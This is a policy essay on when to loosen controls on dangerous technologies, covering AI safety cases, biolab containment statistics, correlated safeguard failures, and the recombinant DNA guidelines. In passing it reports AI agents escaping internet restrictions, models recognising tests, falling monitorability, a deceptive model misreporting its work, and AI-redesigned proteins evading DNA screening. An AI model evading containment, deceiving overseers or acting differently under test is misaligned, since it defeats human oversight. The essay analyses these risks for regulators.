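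The race argument is therefore persuasive against a long pause by one country, but much weaker against modest rules. A 90-day wait between models would shorten a four-month lead by at most three months, and possibly less, because rivals who learn from the leader's products would slow down too. Repeated waits would add up, so the leader would eventually need its rivals to accept similar limits.

Some controls do not depend on a rival's cooperation. Incident reports and outside tests take little time compared with a training run. Better security for the model weights slows research somewhat, but it also protects the lead, because a rival has to build its own model if it cannot steal one.

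## Judging whether containment is good enough

A regulator has to make two separate findings before it can fully relax the rules. Phase 3 can begin once laboratories can contain the technology, and Phase 4 can begin once the world could withstand its release. For AI, containment would mean that developers can train and test a dangerous model without the model or its weights getting out of the laboratory. Withstanding release would mean that somebody could publish the weights without causing a catastrophe.

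Containment inside a laboratory is much easier to judge than protection outside it. A laboratory has a boundary, a known staff and an owner who can switch the machines off, so testers can attack it, repair what breaks and attack it again. Nobody can release a dangerous pathogen or model on purpose to see whether the public copes. Protection outside the laboratory also depends on millions of hospitals, companies and governments, and an attacker can choose the weakest. It has to keep working for years, including against versions of the technology that did not exist when the regulator made its finding.

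### How a safety case works

A safety case is the usual way to argue that a hazardous system is safe enough. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore energy companies and makers of military aircraft later adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release.

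A safety case has four parts. The example is an imaginary training run:

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What is safe, where and for how long | This model can train in this cluster for three months without affecting any outside system |
| Argument | Why the claim should be true | The cluster has no route to the internet, a monitor would notice the model looking for one, and staff could stop the run in time |
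| Evidence | Support for each step of the argument | Results of attacks on the cluster, the monitor's detection rate and timed shutdown drills |
| Challenge | Reasons the argument might fail | The model may hide its intentions from the monitor |

Safety engineers call a successful challenge a *defeater*. The developer can answer it with better evidence, change the system or narrow the claim. In the example, the developer might add a second monitor or limit the claim to a less capable model.

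*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The paper raises three problems with the claim that the company could shut the agent down in time. Staff might respond too slowly after detecting a problem, the agent might become more capable during the period the case covers, and shutting it down would not fix robots that customers had already bought with its code in them.

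Barrett and colleagues also worry that officials will approve cases they do not understand, especially when they are in a hurry or an AI system wrote the document. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried these tests on real decision-makers, but a regulator could reasonably start by asking an official what evidence would change their mind.

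Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases tend to start too late. Developers finish a model, test it and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. An AI safety case should therefore start before training, with choices such as which dangerous material to leave out of the data, and continue until the developer retires the model.

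A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but a 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left many hazards unresolved.

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* includes a similar objection, that asking people to argue for safety encourages motivated reasoning. A safety case therefore needs to be challenged by someone who gains nothing if it succeeds. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such ties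 in an open letter.

Even a sound safety case leaves some risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. British safety regulators usually expect companies to reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost far more than it was worth. This rule is practical when the worst outcome is an explosion at one plant. If the worst outcome is human extinction, almost no precaution is too expensive, and the company selling the model should not decide where to stop. A regulator should set the acceptable level of risk before it reads the safety case.

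### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its agents got past restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal to work towards, and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

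The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main recommendations. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own test environments using partly trained models, and keep records that an agent cannot alter. A live monitor should alert staff and automatically pause a run before it does harm. Developers should also track how often models recognise tests, and stop if the rate passes a set limit.

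These precautions are sensible, but they are closer to a list of evidence than a complete case. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow them and still use the model dangerously inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure they would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be a large improvement.

OpenAI had gone further by November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says frontier training should take place without live internet access, and that OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI also regularly has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their test environments or contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests are good evidence about containment because the attackers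 are about as capable as the models OpenAI needs to contain. But OpenAI runs the attacks and reviews the results itself.

Much of the argument depends on *monitorability*, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will cheat on this test" in its reasoning is much easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders should therefore not see a model's reasoning during training, because a model penalised for suspicious thoughts may learn to hide them.

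OpenAI reported a fall in monitorability for GPT-6.1 Astra. Any safety case that relied on the previous detection rate would need new evidence, even if the monitor had not changed. The company's proposal to make monitorability a condition for further progress is partly a response to such problems. Honesty can also get worse. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users the truth about what it had done.

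### How often biological laboratories fail

AI laboratories have a short record of containing dangerous models, and the breaches of 2026 show that it is poor. Biological laboratories have been containing dangerous organisms for much longer. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections among laboratory workers, eight deaths and 16 pathogen escapes, found by searching journals, databases and news reports.

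Half the infections were from one common type of salmonella, including an American outbreak that infected 109 people in teaching and clinical laboratories. The escapes were more worrying, with anthrax, polio and the SARS virus each escaping three times and the smallpox virus once.

Poor procedures, or failure to follow good ones, caused 69% of the infections. Experience did not reliably prevent this. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) examined nine incidents and found that most of the people affected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years.

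The true totals are certainly higher. Blacksell and colleagues warned that relying on public reports biased their results, and 238 of their 309 infections were in the United States, probably more because of American reporting than because of American laboratories. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* concluded that no existing list of such events was complete. A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. It covered three more years and drew on many more reports, so the higher count does not show that laboratories became more dangerous.

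To turn these counts into a rate, a regulator needs to know how many people were doing the work. American laboratories handling the most dangerous listed pathogens reported 639 possible releases from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, none of which led to a death or spread to anyone else. About 10,600 people had permission to work with these pathogens in 2010. If that number was typical of the whole period, the rate was about 1.5 infections per 10,000 authorized workers each year.

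That record is good partly because most of the organisms spread poorly between people, so an infected worker was usually the only victim. The SARS virus spreads more easily. In the year after the 2003 epidemic, it infected workers at laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* notes that the laboratory in Taiwan operated at the highest containment level. In Beijing, the infection spread to relatives and hospital staff, and one worker's mother died. Health officials stopped the outbreak by tracing and isolating contacts, a remedy they would not have for a copied model.

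A regulator should therefore expect occasional failures even from well-run laboratories. Whether the failure rate is acceptable depends on what escapes and whether anyone can recover it.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers try 3,000 times to make a model break out, and it never does. If the true chance of a failure in each trial is p, the probability of a clean record is:

(1 − p)^3,000

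If testers run about 3,000 independent trials without a containment failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures would be only 5%. This is the lowest limit they can claim with that confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same limit.

A failure rate of up to 0.1% could mean as many as 1,000 failures in a million uses. There may be none, but 3,000 trials are too few to establish that. To bring the limit down to about one failure in a million uses, the testers would need three million clean trials. If they found a failure and engineers fixed it, the testers would have to start counting again, because the system would have changed.

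Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the discussion of safety cases that a failure may be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen once millions of people use the model. This is a particular problem for AI because one model can do so much work. A failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks might never happen to a single human employee, but it would happen about ten times to a model that does a million tasks.

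The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warned in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in practice. A user can change the context gradually over a long conversation, so testing a model on 3,000 single questions provides little evidence about how it will respond to the 50th message.

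A model that behaves differently when tested is a bigger problem. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 trials would then provide evidence about its normal behaviour, so the limit would rise to 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses.

Testers can make their environments more realistic, or look inside the model for signs that it has detected the test. But neither method is reliable enough to rule out deception by a very capable model. The strongest part of a safety case should therefore be a safeguard that works however the model behaves, such as keeping it off any network.

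### When barriers fail together

Developers usually rely on several barriers, so that one can fail without disaster. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time.

Suppose two containment barriers each fail 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause that defeats both. The shared cause alone makes both fail 0.1% of the time. The other failures, 0.9% for each barrier, coincide by chance about 0.008% of the time. Both barriers therefore fail together about 0.11% of the time, or about 11 times the 0.01% rate for independent barriers.

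A third barrier would barely help if the same cause defeated it too:

| Number of barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

With two barriers, halving the shared failures would reduce the total to about 0.06%, much more useful than adding a third barrier. A regulator should therefore examine what the barriers have in common before considering how many there are.

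It is easy to overlook a single cause that could make several safeguards fail together. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power lines, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the plant's many backup generators because they were located where the water could reach them.

In an AI laboratory, the shared cause may be a piece of software, an administrator's password or a similar model. If a developer trains two models on the same data and uses one to monitor the other, the monitor may miss the behaviour it should catch. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) gives another example, in which the blind spots of AI coding agents gradually become part of the tests meant to catch their mistakes.

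Even a tenth is too optimistic if somebody is trying to break containment. Accidents strike barriers more or less at random, but a hacker or a capable model can search for a single weakness that defeats them all. Using different suppliers, separate teams and at least one physical barrier makes such a weakness less likely. Testers should also attack the whole system at once, because testing each barrier separately will not reveal the weaknesses they share.

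### How fine a shield to build

For Phase 4, Forrest treated the quality of the active shield as a matter of balancing costs:

total cost = building the shield + fighting what gets through + local damage + surveillance

A finer shield raises the first cost but lowers the next two, and the best balance depends partly on how complicated the shield has to be. Forrest also suggested that the shield might suppress machines, or even research, that violated the safety standards. That would give a great deal of power to whoever wrote the standards, a drawback that his formula for how fine to make the shield does not include.

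The same trade-off applies to pandemics. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a threat. If 100 people have a new disease when it is identified and the number doubles every week, there would be about two million cases after 100 days without other measures.

A finer shield would act sooner. If sewage monitoring raised the alarm three weeks earlier, there would be about 250,000 cases when the vaccine was ready. If cleaner indoor air and better masks slowed the doubling time to two weeks, there would be only about 14,000, even without the earlier alarm. These figures ignore changes in behaviour, but they show why a vaccine alone would be a coarse shield. Installing better ventilation in millions of buildings is expensive but requires no surveillance. Sewage monitoring requires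 a little surveillance, and tracing individuals' contacts requires far more.

### Patching software and screening DNA

In cybersecurity, the nearest thing to a shield is fixing software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Project Glasswing showed that AI can find flaws much faster than volunteers can fix them. Even then, a fix protects nobody until people install it. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, two months before the attack disrupted hospitals across England. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

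To judge this protection, a regulator should measure the time from the discovery of a flaw to its repair on most affected machines. The slowest organisations matter most. A bank may install a fix the same day, while a small water company may have equipment that nobody has updated for years. If AI lets attackers use a new flaw within hours, a two-week deadline for repairs provides little protection.

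Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous organism. Many of the largest began doing this voluntarily in 2009. The check is one of the least burdensome protections available because it works at a narrow point in the supply chain and affects few ordinary people.

But screening DNA orders is only as effective as the least careful supplier's checks. In a test researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A Microsoft-led team showed in *Science* in 2025 that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed them. Software developers released an update that caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The remaining 3% could still matter, because an attacker needs only one that works. Customers could also bypass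 the companies by using machines that make DNA in their own laboratories, unless the machines' manufacturers build in similar checks.

Both defences improved when somebody attacked them and published enough for others to respond. A regulator could run such tests every few months, using harmless sequences and approved hacking exercises. The results would be closer to trial evidence for outside protection, though the regulator still could not test the whole world at once.

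### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University argued that governments should plan for dangerous AI capabilities to spread. The first developer to reach a capability spends a great deal, but the cost then falls quickly. Preventing others from reaching it would require increasingly intrusive controls. Toner called the time between the first frontier model with a capability and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*, and argued that governments should use it to prepare.

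The buffer is useful only if it is long enough:

time to build the defence < time before the capability spreads

Open-weight models trail the frontier by only six to seven months in cybersecurity, so hospitals that need two years to replace vulnerable equipment will be exposed for well over a year. A government can shorten that exposure by starting the replacement before the breakthrough or by delaying the spread of the new capability. Toner's argument is a good reason to doubt that restrictions can work forever, but temporary restrictions can still lengthen the buffer between a breakthrough and its spread.

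Outsiders also need to know when the buffer has begun. If a company keeps its most capable model secret for six months, defenders may learn of the danger just as competitors catch up. Developers should therefore have to tell the people responsible for defence about a dangerous capability before releasing the model.

In a related proposal, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that society should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, which he called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. His examples include vaccines, air filtering, secure software and more resilient local supplies of energy and food. He preferred defences that many people can run independently, because a central authority strong enough to protect everybody could also oppress them.

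This would concentrate less power than Forrest's shield, but it would leave more gaps. Nobody would be responsible for closing them, and few companies can make money from preventing a disaster that may never happen. Buterin doubted that defence alone would be ready in time. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years in an emergency, to give people more time.

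### Whether society can absorb the harm

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case against relying on restriction. They think governments should focus on *resilience*, which means making harm less likely to spread and easier to recover from. Restrictions have to work on every capable developer in the world, so a single leak can defeat them. Restrictions also leave the technology with a few companies, which creates single points of failure and leaves fewer people studying its problems.

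Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often cannot tell whether a request is dangerous. A fraudulent email may look like ordinary marketing, so email filters and banks are better placed to stop the fraud than the model that wrote it. Automated tools for finding software flaws once raised similar fears, but defenders used them to make software safer. People can also support resilience without agreeing on how dangerous AI will become. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes it among measures that should be worth taking even if the worst risks never appear.

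This argument works well for fraud, most hacking and many accidents, because the victims can recover and learn from them. It is much weaker for harms that society cannot absorb. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, sort cases of losing control of AI by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. *Deviations* cause limited damage and are fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* losses of control cause great damage but people can still stop them, though this may require enormous sacrifices. A *strict* loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction, so nobody would survive to learn from it.

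Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that such scenarios assume people will give powerful AI systems important jobs without proper oversight. They expect companies to adopt AI slowly in dangerous settings, which would leave time to correct mistakes. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports both sides. The company detected the attack and survived it, as a resilient organisation should. But the agents were in an internal test, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection.

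The disagreement is therefore mostly about the worst plausible harm in each domain. A regulator could let a hacking tool circulate when organisations can repair the damage faster than attackers can cause it. It should demand much more before allowing the release of a model that could help someone make a pandemic pathogen, since an outbreak could kill millions before defences were ready. None of the defences now proposed comes close to adequate protection against a model that might copy itself and resist shutdown. Patching would make some computers harder to take over, but nobody has shown how to find and remove every copy.

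## Loosening the controls and tightening them again

A regulator that has decided a protection works must still choose which rules to drop, in what order, and what would bring them back. The rules for recombinant DNA are the best example. Between 1974 and 1982, American scientists and officials went from halting the riskiest experiments to lightly supervising most of the field, and they left a detailed record of how they did it.

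### The moratorium

In recombinant DNA research, scientists usually put the spliced DNA into a bacterium, which copies the DNA whenever it divides. In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing an early experiment of this kind. He wanted to attach bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters.

Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how the objections began. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg after one of Berg's students mentioned the plan at a workshop. Pollack feared that the usual laboratory bacterium, *Escherichia coli*, might carry the virus's genes into people, because the species lives in the human gut. Many molecular biologists also had little training in handling dangerous microbes. Some still moved virus cultures by sucking them up a glass tube, with a cotton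 plug to protect their mouths.

Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 scientists at a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and Berg chaired the committee it set up. In a letter published in July 1974, the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from tumour viruses. Nobody could enforce this moratorium, but scientists generally kept to it.

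The letter also called for an international meeting, and about 150 scientists from 15 countries came to the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, they agreed to resume most experiments, with containment matched to each one's estimated risk. In Forrest's terms, they wanted to move from Phase 2 to Phase 3, using laboratories that mostly existed already.

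### How an experiment got its level

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines combined physical barriers with biological ones, which meant using bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
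| P2 | Safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into with gloves, and further barriers around them |
| EK1 | K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with approved carriers for the foreign DNA |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12 that needs nutrients it would not find in nature, and that sunlight and bile kill |
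| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness tests in animals had confirmed |

A scientist first checked whether the experiment was on the list of banned experiments. If it was not, the required containment level depended mainly on where the DNA came from. DNA from animals closely related to humans needed more containment because it was more likely to include a virus that could infect people. A toxin gene or a dangerous source organism raised the level, and purifying the DNA beforehand could lower it.

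A stronger barrier of one kind could partly make up for a weaker barrier of the other. To copy random fragments of monkey DNA, a scientist could use EK2 bacteria in a P4 laboratory or EK3 bacteria in a P3 laboratory. Work with most plant DNA required only EK1 bacteria in a P2 laboratory.

To qualify as EK2, a strain had to let no more than about one bacterium in 100 million survive with its new DNA outside the laboratory. The expected number of survivors after a spill is:

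survivors = bacteria released × fraction that survive

Spilling a small flask of ten billion bacteria would leave about 100 survivors. Spilling a ten-litre tank with a billion bacteria per millilitre would leave about 100,000. The weakened strain was therefore much less reassuring at industrial volumes, and the NIH treated large cultures separately.

These levels ranked hazards that nobody had observed, so they were less precise than they looked. Fredrickson, who became NIH director in 1975, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the advisory committee settled the levels by parliamentary procedure. He insisted on a public hearing before he accepted the result.

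### Rules with no way to change them

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who would have known how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. But the guidelines included no procedure for changing them, so they stayed almost the same for two and a half years while the science advanced. Britain wrote a short set of minimum rules at about the same time and let a central committee develop them case by case.

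American officials also had to deal with Congress, the courts and local governments. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, some with heavy penalties, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. An environmental group sued to stop all recombinant DNA research.

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a citizens' board studied the risks. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of its members had known anything about recombinant DNA. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed in February 1977. Time's *Doomsday* described the city's standards as only slightly stricter than the national ones.

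The Cambridge board is good evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical risk if they have enough time. A few other cities and two states also made the guidelines compulsory. Scientists had feared that dozens of places would write conflicting rules, but most of these cities and states adopted the NIH's.

### Testing the danger directly

Experts on infection met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and concluded that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. Critics wanted this informed judgement tested by experiment.

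Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH designed an experiment around polyoma, a virus that easily infects mice. They would put the virus's complete DNA into K-12, give the bacteria to mice, and look for signs of infection. If a bacterium could spread a virus's genes to an animal, this experiment had a good chance of detecting it.

The researchers first needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, though less than a thousandth of a microgram could still be enough. Mice that ate far larger amounts did not become infected.

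The results with bacteria were mostly reassuring. No mice became infected after swallowing or being injected with live K-12 carrying one copy of the viral DNA. But some did become infected after being injected with a bacterial virus carrying two joined copies.

Most researchers in the field took this to mean that putting a virus's DNA into bacteria made it much less dangerous. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon disagreed in *Nature* in December 1979, because the infections showed that polyoma could reach an animal by a route that did not exist in nature. They were right that the experiment did not rule out all risk, and it tested only one virus in one kind of animal. But it made the most feared accident, an epidemic spread by ordinary gut bacteria, look very unlikely.

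The experiment began late partly because of the controls. It needed a P4 laboratory, and opponents sued to block it in 1977. A judge ruled for the government the following March. A regulator that wants to base its rules on evidence should give this kind of experiment priority access to secure laboratories and a quick review, because others are waiting for the result.

### How much each revision exempted

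The first full revision took effect in January 1979. It lowered most containment levels, exempted some of the safest experiments and, most importantly, set out how to make further changes. Anybody could propose a change, which the NIH published at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public. An official then published a decision. The NIH then changed the guidelines about every three months.

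The main steps, according to Talbot and Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, were:

| Date | What changed | Work affected |
|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | Lower levels in general; some experiments exempt | The classes with the lowest apparent hazard |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some K-12 experiments; many scientists had to notify only a local committee | Part of the K-12 work, which made up about 80% of all studies |
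| November 1980 | Lower containment for more kinds of host cell; less notification | Further K-12 and other work |
| July 1981 | K-12 and a few other hosts exempt | Roughly 80% of all studies |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding | Mainly the remaining fifth |

The 80% figure is the share of studies that used K-12, so it slightly overstates the share that became exempt. NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions*, from a much later version of the guidelines, still lists kinds of *E. coli* work that need review.

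Some scientists wanted to go further, and in April 1981 the committee discussed a proposal by David Baltimore and Allan Campbell to make the guidelines voluntary and abolish all penalties. Several of Asilomar's organisers now supported such changes. The committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for an alternative from Susan Gottesman, which kept the rules compulsory and required prior review of certain experiments. It was sensible to stop there, because prior review affected few scientists and covered the least understood work.

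### Companies and the ten-litre limit

The NIH could punish scientists by taking away their grants. It did so after Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorised genetic treatment on two patients in 1980. It had no such power over companies that paid for their own research.

Firms could comply voluntarily, and from January 1980 the guidelines included a procedure for this. A company could register experiments, submit its safety committee's membership for checking, and ask the NIH to keep its trade secrets. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their committees. Some experiments with more than ten litres of culture needed the director's approval, and companies sought it even though the law did not require them to. The NIH approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone and other proteins this way.

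Companies had good reasons to cooperate. Approval reassured customers and local officials, and refusing might have revived the bills in Congress. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, noted in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the government then provided most of the field's funding. AI developers depend far less on public grants, so their voluntary compliance would be more fragile.

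### Releasing organisms outdoors

The 1976 guidelines had banned the deliberate release of recombinant organisms. Relaxing this ban was harder than relaxing the laboratory rules, because the evidence about K-12 was of little use. K-12 was safe largely because it survived poorly outside the laboratory, but a bacterium meant to protect crops has to survive in a field.

In 1983 the NIH approved a test by Steven Lindow of the University of California, Berkeley. He had removed a gene that helps a common bacterium form ice on leaves, and hoped that spraying the altered bacteria on potato plants would protect them from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin and his allies sued, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because the NIH had not properly assessed the test's environmental effects. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company developing a similar product,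 for injecting its bacteria into trees on its roof without permission.

The Reagan administration published its Coordinated Framework for biotechnology in June 1986. It divided responsibility among the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration. The agencies would use existing laws and judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, whether or not it was genetically engineered. The first authorised tests of the frost bacteria took place in California in 1987.

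Using existing laws avoided a long fight in Congress, but Congress had written none of them for biotechnology. *Regulating Biotechnology Research* (1987) warned that the agencies' responsibilities overlapped in some places and left gaps in others, so applicants might look for the most lenient agency. Delay was also expensive, since a late approval could mean missing the growing season and waiting another year. AI regulators could face both problems if each agency supervises the uses it already knows.

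### What the scientists left out

Critics complained that the scientists had chosen the questions as well as answering them. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the meeting's own summary, says the meeting was held to review scientific progress and discuss how to deal with biological hazards. The organisers put aside weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Walters admired the meeting but acknowledged that it was partly private and that its invitation list was narrow.

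The NIH corrected some of this. It added two non-scientists to the advisory committee in 1976 and enlarged it to 25 voting members in 1978, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local safety committee had to include two outsiders. These members could challenge the scientists but still depended on them for most of the facts.

The committee did much less about weapons. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft statement on environmental effects, listed deliberate misuse among the issues people had raised. But in June 1982 the committee decided not to ban the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons, because an international treaty already prohibited such weapons.

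The treaty had no effective way to check compliance. Harris, in *Dual-Use Threats*, describes how the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme to about 65,000 people after agreeing to the treaty. Some of them worked on making germs that resisted antibiotics and vaccines. A sentence in American research guidelines would not have stopped this work. But the committee treated a legal ban as a working protection, and a regulator deciding when to loosen controls could easily make the same mistake.

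The success of self-regulation also had a downside, which Reynolds observed: it led to little public debate about genetically modified products in the 1980s and early 1990s. Measurable public concern appeared in the United States only in the late 1990s, when farmers were already growing modified crops, and opponents of the technology were then able to lead the debate.

### Good sequencing or a small hazard

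By 1983 scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones, and nobody had demonstrated any harm. If there were three million clones and somebody would have noticed any illness they caused, then by the rule for clean test records, the chance of harm per clone was below about one in a million. But some illnesses could have gone unnoticed, and the clones were not independent trials.

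We can learn very little from the record about how well the containment worked. If the organisms were harmless, they would have hurt nobody even if the P3 laboratories had leaked every day. The history of recombinant DNA is therefore weak evidence that staged controls can contain a serious danger.

The recombinant DNA case is much better evidence about how to relax controls. In 1974 the scientists did not know that the hazard was small, and they had reasonable grounds for caution. They began with strict rules and loosened them as they gathered evidence. Walters estimated that the controls delayed research by two or three years at most, and he blamed the delay more on the lack of a procedure for revising the rules than on their initial strictness.

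Forrest's phases also do not include the way this case ended. Nobody built an outside protection against escaped bacteria, but the NIH dropped most of the controls because it had learned that ordinary K-12 experiments did not need one. A regulator should be able to lift controls for this reason. Otherwise it will keep restricting harmless work until somebody finishes a protection that the work does not need.

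AI developers would find it harder to rely on a record of harmless use. E. coli K-12 has been the same strain since the 1920s, so each year's experience added to the last. A frontier model lasts only months before a more capable one replaces it, and the old model's harmless record does not establish that the new one is safe.

### Four choices when loosening a rule

Regulators first have to decide who must prove what. Under the NIH guidelines, an experiment stayed subject to controls until the NIH had heard public comments and found that the experiment posed no significant risk. Restoring a control should take less proof than loosening one, as with the original triggers.

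A regulator can build this difference into its thresholds. For example, it could relax supervision once a monitor has caught 99% of a model's simulated escape attempts in two successive reviews, and restore it if the rate falls below 97% in any one review. The gap prevents small random changes in the results from switching the rules on and off.

The regulator also has to choose which control to loosen first. The NIH generally lowered physical containment and moved notification to local committees before it exempted whole classes of work. It makes sense to start with controls that are burdensome but easy to restore, such as a long waiting period. Reporting requirements should stay until late, because they take little work to meet and help officials notice if they have made a mistake. Permission to publish a model's weights should come last, since nobody can recall the weights once they are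 out.

In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen (2010) looked for American health, safety and environmental rules that officials had designed to change as they learned more. For such a rule, officials must commit in advance to reconsidering it and organise the collection of evidence. They found few examples, one of which was air quality, where the law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards every five years. The recombinant DNA guidelines qualified after 1978, because the NIH had both a procedure for revising them and a programme of risk experiments.

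Reviews can run late, as the air-quality reviews often do, but an expiry date takes effect even if nobody acts. If controls expire, a company that wants looser rules only has to delay the decision to renew them. While the technology is still dangerous, permissions should expire instead, so that the company has to return with new evidence. Emergency powers should also expire, because officials may otherwise keep them out of habit.

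Finally, when the regulator loosens a control, it should name the events that would bring the control back, such as an escape, a failed test or a more capable model, and say who can act on them and how quickly. It also has to keep the means of restoring the control, because a laboratory that has dismissed its safety staff cannot return to strict containment immediately.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

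*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In 2011, groups in the Netherlands and Wisconsin announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets.

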